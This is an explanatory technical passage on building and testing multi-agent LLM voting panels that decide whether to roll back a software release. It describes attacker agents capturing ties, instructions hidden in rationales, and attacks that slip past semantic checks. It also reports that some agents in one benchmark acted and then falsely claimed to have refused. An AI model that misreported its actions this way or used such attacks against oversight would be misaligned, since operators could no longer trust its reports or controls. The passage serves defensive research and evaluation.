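The rollback panel votes 6 to 4, a margin of 2. The team requires a margin of more than 2, so the first round aborts. The sides disagree about whether the new code or a regional outage caused the errors. The regional breakdown, E2, shows where errors occurred but not which software version produced them. The team therefore sends all ten agents E2 and the affected region's error rates for each version.

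Suppose this regional data shows that servers there still running the old version worked normally. An outage would have affected both versions, so the new code is the more likely cause. Agents 1 to 5 correct their scope from all regions to one but keep their verdict, and agent 8 switches to rolling back. Rolling back now leads 7 to 3, a margin of 4, and has led for two rounds, so the panel commits to it. Agent 9's rationale still fails the check against the error log, so it stays out of the explanation.

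The new evidence justifies the second round. Repeating the same question until the margin is large enough would bring back many of the errors that the margin rule prevents. In the earlier example of two attackers and eight honest agents with independent errors, requiring a margin above 2 kept wrong decisions to 6%. Allowing up to three fresh votes on the same evidence raises wrong decisions to about 13%, although it also raises right decisions from 26% to 55%.

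An abort also favours one outcome. If the panel reaches no decision, the release stays in place, which is agent 10's goal. An attacker who wants to keep the existing state only has to block a decision, which takes fewer votes than winning one. The team should choose in advance what happens after an abort, preferably something easy to reverse. In this case, it could send the affected region's traffic to servers running the old version.

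### Whether agents hold back unprompted

A team might hope that agents will choose "need more data" whenever the evidence is inadequate. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, tested how well single agents recognise when not to act. They built 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. In each pair, the agent should act in the first task but not in the second, which differs by one change, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or a conflicting record. An agent passes only if it acts in the first and explicitly refuses or asks for clarification in the second, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

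The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. On average, models acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks that called for action but held back in only 59.1% of those that did not. The hardest of the eight categories was conflicting evidence, which is close to the rollback panel's problem. Models passed an average of 28% of pairs in that category. Models held back no more reliably when the task would change something than when it only asked for a report.

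Agents often acted even though they had the information that should have stopped them. When the reason to stop appeared only during the task, a tool had already returned it in 74% of the failures. Some agents cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the tasks that called for restraint, the agent acted and then claimed to have refused.

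A panel with a margin rule can compensate for some of this. Suppose that the evidence supports no verdict and each of eight honest agents independently answers "need more data" 59% of the time. In the worst case, the remaining honest agents all choose the same verdict and both attackers join them. If the rule requires a margin above 2, the panel commits to that verdict only when three or fewer honest agents answer "need more data", which happens about 19% of the time. A single agent would wrongly choose a verdict 41% of the time, and so would eight honest agents that always gave the same answer as each other.

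Code should therefore decide when to abort, using the counts and evidence checks. The agents also shouldn't be able to carry out the rollback, because a refusal can't stop a rollback that has already happened.

### Blocking an action until a quorum approves it

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system that separates approval from execution. To change a company's cloud infrastructure, an agent submits the evidence it used and a contract that specifies the change and the conditions that must still hold afterwards. A panel of validators, which are models with read-only access, then votes to approve or reject that exact change. Only a separate program, the execution gate, can carry it out.

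Riskier changes go to larger panels. The risk score R, from 0 to 1, combines several ratings on the same scale:

R = 1 − (1 − R₀)(1 − ηU), where R₀ = max(B × P, γI, λD)

B is the share of the infrastructure affected, P the level of privilege needed, I how irreversible the change is, D how sensitive the data is, and U how incomplete or old the evidence is. The team sets the weights η, γ and λ. Suppose they are all 1 and the rollback has B = 0.8, P = 0.5, I = 0.2 and D = 0.1. R₀ is then 0.4. Poor evidence (U = 0.5) raises R to 0.70, which makes approval harder to obtain. Once the regional data arrives and U falls to 0.1, R falls to 0.46.

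In the evaluation, low, medium and high risk meant two, four and seven validators. To approve a change, the panel has to meet several conditions:

- Validators must differ in their models and roles, and no two may have made the same past mistakes too often. This limit tightens as risk rises.
- Each approval counts in proportion to the validator's expertise and a confidence score, and the total must reach a threshold that rises with risk. The control software calculates the confidence from past performance, so a validator can't simply claim to be certain.
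- No validator with a critical role, such as security, may reject the change with high confidence.

Each validator signs its vote along with fingerprints of the contract and the evidence, and a number that identifies the current state of the infrastructure. The gate recalculates which validators should have voted and checks their signatures. The approval becomes invalid if anyone alters the contract, or if someone repairs the release during the vote, which changes the state number. When no suitable panel is available, the system rejects the change or escalates it.

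He and Yu tested this on synthetic scenarios, with 250 safe and 120 unsafe changes that they had not used for calibration. They ran each scenario five times.

| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| One agent checking its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel using one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Semantic Quorum Assurance | 0.3% | 3.1% |

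The 0.3% is about two of 600 runs. The median check took 1.45 seconds for low-risk changes and 4.12 seconds for high-risk ones. He and Yu compare these times with a 12-minute wait for human review, which they assumed rather than measured.

The comparison with the single-model panel exaggerates the value of diversity. That panel used only a compact, fast model, while the full system could also draw on two frontier models, so the two differed in ability as well as diversity. Other tests still suggest that several parts of the design helped. Unsafe approvals rose to 6.9% without the diversity requirement, 3.7% without vetoes and 2.1% without confidence weighting. With simulated validators whose failures were perfectly correlated, the rate was 8.4%.

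The main results also leave out 30 ambiguous scenarios, in which the right response was to reject the change or escalate it. The evaluation therefore provides little evidence about how well the system recognises that it shouldn't decide. The unsafe changes in the evaluation resembled honest mistakes, and the reported tests didn't include corrupted validators, which could, for example, block every rollback if they had a veto.

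The rollback panel could use this system after it commits to either rolling back or keeping the release. If it chooses to roll back, a new set of validators would check the specific commands, including whether the previous version is still available and works with the current database.

He and Yu warn that people who review dozens of harmless requests an hour start approving them carelessly, so a panel should escalate sparingly. Whoever receives the question needs the counts, the strongest checked argument on each side and the reason the panel stopped. An emergency override is also necessary for when the models are unavailable, and it should require strong authentication and leave a record for later review.

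### What to record

A later reviewer should be able to rerun the decision and get the same result. This takes more than the final recommendation:

- each original and revised proposal, signed by its agent;
- the parsed fields, with the version of the parser;
- the list of verdicts, tie-break rule, quorum, required margin, similarity threshold and version of the encoder;
- copies or fingerprints of the evidence as it stood at the time;
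- each round's votes, including missing ones;
- the outcome, with the reason for any abort and the name of anyone who took over the decision.

The record should also include aborted rounds. Otherwise, someone could rerun the panel until it gave the answer they wanted and keep only the last count.

A signature identifies the agent that submitted a text and reveals any later change to it. It doesn't show whether the text is true, so agent 9's signature on its false figure of 14% is still valid.

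In H-CSC's records, the fingerprint of a commit covers the vote count and margin if the commit is to a verdict alone, but not if it is to a verdict and reasons. The protocol made the second kind of commit when two attackers captured a 5 to 5 tie, so the fingerprint didn't cover the tie. Including the vote count and margin in both kinds of fingerprint would be an easy improvement.

### Auditing without the texts

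Sometimes a team can't keep the proposals, because the rationales may contain personal data that it has to delete, or the panel may belong to another company that shares only its decisions. Xu and Ounis tested whether an auditor with only a compact sketch of the proposals, such as the geometric median of their embeddings, could still detect a false account of the panel's reasoning.

In their experiment, an untrusted intermediary gives the auditor a statement of what the panel concluded and why. The auditor measures the distance between the statement's embedding and the sketch, and rejects the statement if the distance is too large. The test used the 350 faithful and corrupted statements described earlier, all of which contained the correct verdict.

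| What the auditor holds | AUROC | Corrupted statements caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding sketch | 0.741 | 21% |
| Best word-based sketch | 0.642 | 19% |
| Ordinary hash of the texts | 0.500 | 0% |
| Verdict only | 0.500 | 0% |

A hash changes completely when one character of the text changes, so it can't match even a faithful paraphrase. The verdict alone can't help because every statement has the correct verdict. The sketch did better because similar texts produce nearby embeddings.

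The AUROC of 0.741 combines both kinds of corruption. For substituted reasoning alone, the AUROC was 0.770 and the auditor caught 29%. For altered scope, which encoders tend to miss, the AUROC was 0.617 and the auditor caught 10%.

A detection rate of 21% is too low for routine use. If one statement in 100 is corrupted, an auditor who checks 1,000 will flag about two corrupted statements and 50 faithful ones. The experiment also favoured the auditor, because the researchers built each sketch only from honest proposals, while a real panel's sketch could include agent 9's proposal.

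When the texts are available, the sketch adds no information, because the auditor can compute it from the signed proposals and the published encoder. The sketch wouldn't help if the encoder were missing either, since the auditor needs the encoder to compare a statement with the sketch. When Xu and Ounis gave the auditor all the texts, the same share of corrupted statements got through with the sketch as without it.

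If the rationales have to be deleted, the parsed slots are probably more useful to keep than a sketch, provided they contain no personal data. Suppose the intermediary claims the panel recommended rolling back because errors rose to 14%. The embedding of that claim would be very close to the embedding of the true one, but the stored slots from agents 1 to 5 all contain the correct figure, 1.4%.

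## Testing the whole procedure

A complete record lets a reviewer rerun one decision, but a team deciding whether to use a panel needs results from many questions. The team has to run both the panel and simpler systems on the same questions, and plant the attackers itself so that it knows which agents are honest.

### Baselines at equal cost

The full procedure should compete with at least three simpler systems:

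1. **The best single agent**, with the panel's entire budget. The team should choose this agent on separate questions, because choosing the winner on the test questions rewards luck.
2. **A plain majority** of the agents' first verdicts.
3. **The same majority with a signed record**, which adds signatures and a required margin but no scoring, revision or comparison of meanings.

A panel that can't beat the single agent isn't worth running, at least for accuracy. If it beats the single agent but not the signed majority, the team can drop the more elaborate steps.

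The methods being compared should use the same number of tokens, counting both what the models read and what they write. Suppose each of ten rollback agents reads 3,000 tokens of instructions and logs and writes 500, so the first vote takes 35,000 tokens. A round of revision, in which each agent also reads 1,500 tokens of other proposals, takes another 50,000. The single agent should then get 85,000 tokens, enough to answer 24 times and take its most common verdict. A plain majority vote could use the same number of tokens to poll 24 agents instead of ten. Tokens used by filters, evaluators and retries count too. If output tokens cost more than input tokens, the team should match total prices instead of token counts.

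Baselines also need the same settings as the system under test. Xu and Ounis found that, for an earlier version of their paper, they had run one baseline with a similarity threshold of 0.70 radians and H-CSC with 0.65, and had not reported the difference.

### Panels against one model

Most of the recent comparisons that give both methods equal compute find little or no gain in accuracy from letting agents talk to each other. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested debates of three agents over three rounds with 23 small models. Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 percentage points on school mathematics, 6.6 on general knowledge and 5.7 on commonsense questions. The advantage disappeared when debate was compared with a vote among nine independent answers from the same model, and the vote beat debate by 2.3 points on the commonsense questions. Both methods generated about the same number of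 tokens, but debate processed 3.4 times as many in total because agents reread each other's messages. With the same total number of tokens, the vote could have used about 30 answers.

*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) compared debate with voting on open-weight models, using the same compute limit for both. Debate did only slightly better on average because many of its wins and losses cancelled out.

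*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared one agent with five multi-agent designs on questions that require combining several facts. Each system had the same budget of thinking tokens, which models use for intermediate reasoning. The single agent was best or statistically tied for best at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too little for useful reasoning. At 500 tokens, it averaged 39% across four models and two datasets, and debate averaged 38%. An ensemble, in which several workers answer independently and a judge picks one answer, averaged 31%. The ensemble is the design most like the rollback panel, but splitting 500 tokens among its workers left each of them few tokens for reasoning.

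Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical argument. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the single agent can read, and M the messages that other agents write from C. Processing can't add information about Y, so

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. An ideal reader of C therefore does at least as well as an ideal reader of M. Real models often lose track of long or noisy contexts, and Tran and Kiela expect multi-agent designs to become competitive there. The argument also assumes that one agent can have all the evidence, which may not be true when agents belong to different organisations.

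Tran and Kiela count a result as a tie when the confidence intervals overlap. This favors the single agent, because intervals can overlap even when a difference is statistically significant. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on one dataset and a budget of 500 tokens, debate scored 66% and the single agent 60%. Part of that gap may come from different amounts of thinking, since Tran and Kiela found that Gemini's budget setting didn't reliably control how much the model thought.

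Testing at only one budget can overstate or understate the gap between systems. *AgentBalance* (2025) reports each system's score at four token budgets and four latency budgets. On general knowledge questions, its own multi-agent design led another by 10 points at the tightest token budget (71.9% to 61.8%), but led the closest competitor quoted by just over one point at the largest.

These comparisons measured accuracy but not resistance to attack, which is the other reason to build a panel, so the rollback team should also run its baselines with attackers. If two of ten agents are Byzantine and the single agent is chosen at random from the ten, it is compromised in 20% of tests. If a compromised agent is always wrong, a single agent that is right 85% of the time when honest would be right only 68% of the time overall.

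### What to measure

Suppose the team tests its panel on 100 past releases, with eight honest agents and two attackers each time. Engineers have since determined what caused the errors in each release. The results below are invented.

| Measure | Example |
|---|---|
| Commit rate | 80 of 100 rounds end in a decision: 80% |
| Commits that contradict the honest plurality | 4 of 80: 5% |
| Commits that contradict the reference answer | 20 of 80: 25% |
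| Attacks caught at a 5% false-positive rate | a threshold that flags 40 of 800 honest rationales also flags 90 of 200 attacks: 45% |
| Latency | half the decisions take under 40 seconds, and 95% take under three minutes |
| Tokens | 85,000 per question, or about 142,000 per correct commit |

Both error rates in this table are shares of commits. Xu and Ounis divide by all rounds instead, which lowers a system's error rate when it makes no decision. The next table converts their results for 50 climate claims into counts. In these results, the attackers had not read the honest proposals.

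| Method | Commits | Against honest plurality | Against label | Label errors per round | Label errors per commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote weighted by stated confidence | 50 | 6 | 14 | 28% | 28% |
| Plain majority | 45 | 0 | 11 | 22% | 24% |
| Signed majority | 44 | 0 | 10 | 20% | 23% |
| H-CSC | 45 | 1 | 11 | 22% | 24% |
| Strict version of H-CSC | 27 | 1 | 8 | 16% | 30% |

The strict version has the lowest error rate per round but the highest per commit, although with 27 commits the difference could be due to chance. The evaluation has no single-agent baseline, so it can't show whether ten agents did better than one.

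The two kinds of error differ because the honest agents can disagree with the benchmark's label. Their plurality did so on 14 of the 50 tasks, either because the agents misjudged the evidence or because the evidence didn't fully support the label. A protocol that always reported the plurality view correctly would still contradict the label on 28% of tasks.

One of H-CSC's 11 label errors was the captured tie, where the honest plurality matched the label but the protocol returned a different answer. In the other ten, the protocol correctly reported a plurality that differed from the label. A better tie rule would fix the first error, but fixing the other ten would require better agents, better evidence or a corrected label. The plurality and the label also differed on four other tasks, which must be among the five that ended in an abort, so aborting seems to have been useful.

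Xu and Ounis break ties among the honest agents with the protocol's own tie-break order. A commit can therefore count as faithful even when the honest agents were evenly split, so it is safer to report those rounds separately.

Averages can also hide damage. Nilayam and colleagues found that a hostile GPT-4.1 agent did not change how many final answers the honest agents got right on hard maths. The attacker blocked some corrections, but it also discouraged some agents from abandoning right answers. A team should therefore check which answers changed as well as how many were right.

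Latency needs testing under attack because silent attackers can force a panel to wait for its slowest honest members. If each of ten agents independently has a 5% chance of taking more than a minute, waiting for all ten takes more than a minute 40% of the time, while waiting for any eight does so about 1% of the time. But if two of the ten are attackers and stay silent, the panel has to wait for all eight honest agents, which takes more than a minute 34% of the time.

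### Attacks that miss the defence

An earlier version of the H-CSC paper reported that no Byzantine proposal entered the certified group when attackers had read the honest proposals first, and presented this as evidence that the check on meaning worked. Xu and Ounis later withdrew that safety claim because the attacks had never reached the check.

The attack software steered every attacker away from the honest plurality's verdict, so counting the verdicts had usually put the attackers outside the leading group before the check began. None of the attackers that had read the honest proposals gave the plurality's verdict. Among those that hadn't read them, 22 of 100 gave it by accident.

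Xu and Ounis tried 40 verdict-preserving attacks on ten tasks, and the check let 35 of them into the certified group. The protocol committed on all ten tasks, and every certified group contained corrupted reasoning, as happened with the signed majority.

Tightening the similarity threshold from 0.85 to 0.45 radians raised the share of attacks admitted from 85% to 100%. When the stricter check failed, the protocol fell back on certifying the verdict alone, which admits every agent that voted for it. Testing the check by itself would not have revealed this, because the fallback is a different part of the protocol.

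A team can avoid such gaps by planning three tests for every defence: an attack that reaches it, an attacker that knows its rule, and a run with the defence removed. For the rollback panel, the plan might look like this:

| Defence | Attack that reaches it | Attacker that knows the rule | Run without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction filter | an order hidden in a rationale | words the order as a step in the evaluation | readers see the raw rationale |
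| Number check | "14%" in a rationale | writes "seventyfold" instead of a figure | nobody compares figures with the log |
| Word-overlap flag | a false reason for the leading verdict | rearranges the honest agents' words | flag as many rationales at random |
| Required margin | both attackers back the runner-up | aim for an exact tie | the leading verdict always wins |
| Signatures | attackers refuse to sign | sign only results they like | accept unsigned results |
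| Stopping rule | attackers switch sides every round | switch just before the panel would stop | use a fixed number of rounds |

Testing against attackers that know the rule matters because Geng and colleagues found that defences often fail once attacks adapt to them. Running the same attacks without the defence shows whether the defence stopped them, since they might have failed anyway.

The code should also log how often each defence is triggered. In the H-CSC evaluation, none of the 6,000 recorded rounds was aborted for too few signatures, and the Byzantine agents always signed when asked. Those rounds therefore don't test how the procedure handles attackers that withhold signatures.

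The attackers also need checking. Nilayam and colleagues used an attacker only if it reliably gave a wrong answer at the start, and they gave it the same output limit as the honest agents. Comparisons between attackers should change one thing at a time. Xu and Ounis used equal numbers of four types of attack for attackers that wrote without seeing the honest proposals, but a mix of 29, 9, 41 and 21 for those that read the proposals first. Differences between the two groups may therefore come from the type of attack instead of from reading the proposals.

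Testing the procedure without a counting rule takes almost no time if the team has stored the proposals. Xu and Ounis replayed all 6,000 combinations of method, setting and task in 1.3 seconds. Testing it without a filter takes longer, because the models have to read and answer again.

### How many tasks a test needs

A panel that makes no bad commits in 50 rounds may still have a failure rate of nearly 6%. If each round independently fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)⁵⁰. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

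(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

If the true failure rate were higher than 5.8%, at least one failure would appear in 50 rounds more than 95% of the time. When n rounds produce no failures, this upper limit is approximately 3/n, which gives 6% for 50 rounds and 1% for 300.

The honest agents are unanimous in 40% of the H-CSC tasks. These tasks can test an instruction filter or a fact check, but not whether one voting rule is better than another. That leaves 30 contested tasks for comparing voting rules, and zero failures in 30 is compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5%.

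H-CSC's perfect score after the researchers repaired its tie rule is even weaker evidence, because they designed the repair to block the one bad commit in those same 50 tasks. A fair test of the repair needs new tasks.

Comparing two methods takes far more tasks than finding a gross failure. If both methods run on the same tasks, only those on which one commits and the other doesn't reveal a difference in commit rate. Let d be the share of such tasks and δ the difference in commit rate. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of tasks is about

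n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − δ²))² / δ²

For a difference of two percentage points (δ = 0.02), this gives about 780 tasks if d is 4% and 1,960 if d is 10%. Xu and Ounis give the same range, roughly 780 to 2,000. Using separate tasks for each method would require many more, about 3,800 per method at commit rates of 90% and 88%.

They also estimate that 50 shared tasks can detect a difference of about four points, which seems too optimistic. For an exact test to reach significance, the methods would have to differ on at least six of the 50 tasks, all in the same direction, which is a difference of at least 12 points.

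Running each task several times shows how much a system's results vary between runs, but it doesn't replace testing on new tasks. Five runs on each of 50 releases still cover only 50 releases, and a question that misleads the agents once may mislead them every time.

### Recommendations with no single right answer

Many recommendations, such as a plan for recovering from an outage, have no reference answer. A team can still test the procedure by having people rate the advice, planting errors and tracing their effects, and checking whether changes that should not affect the outcome do.

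**Blind human rating** compares the panel's advice with the baselines' advice on the same evidence. Raters shouldn't know which system wrote each text or how the incident turned out, because knowing the outcome makes lucky advice look wise. The texts need the same format and similar length, or raters may recognise the panel by its style. Each rater can choose the recommendation they would act on and mark any claims the evidence doesn't support. With 50 independent comparisons and no ties, one system must win at least 33 for a significant difference at the 5% level.

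A language model can rate more texts than people can, but its ratings first need to be checked against human ratings. Xu and Ounis used GPT-4o to judge how harmful attacks were, and they say about 100 human-labelled proposals are needed before its scores count as measurements.

A team can test the procedure without a reference answer by planting errors, because it knows which claims it falsified. It can change 1.4% to 14% in one proposal, widen "one region" to "all regions" in another, or add a citation to a log entry that doesn't exist, then check whether the error reaches the final recommendation. The team should also run the unaltered proposals, because a system that rejects everything would catch every planted error.

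Planting the error in the shared log instead tests whether the panel notices that E1 and E2 conflict and aborts.

**Paraphrase tests** reword the question or the proposals without changing their meaning. The team can also shuffle the order of the agents, the evidence and the listed verdicts. None of these changes should affect the outcome. Models vary between runs, so the team should also repeat some rounds unchanged for comparison. If the verdict changes in 9% of reworded rounds and 7% of identical reruns, rewording probably has little effect. If a model writes the paraphrases, a person should check a sample of them, since the model may alter a number or drop a condition.

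Shuffling the order of the verdicts would have exposed H-CSC's weakness without a benchmark label or any knowledge of who was honest. In the captured 5 to 5 tie, "support" won only because it came first in the published order, so moving it to the end would have changed the outcome.

A panel that ignored its evidence would pass every paraphrase test, so the team also needs to test changes that should alter the outcome. If the team edits both logs to show that errors stayed at 0.2% after the release, the panel should stop recommending a rollback.
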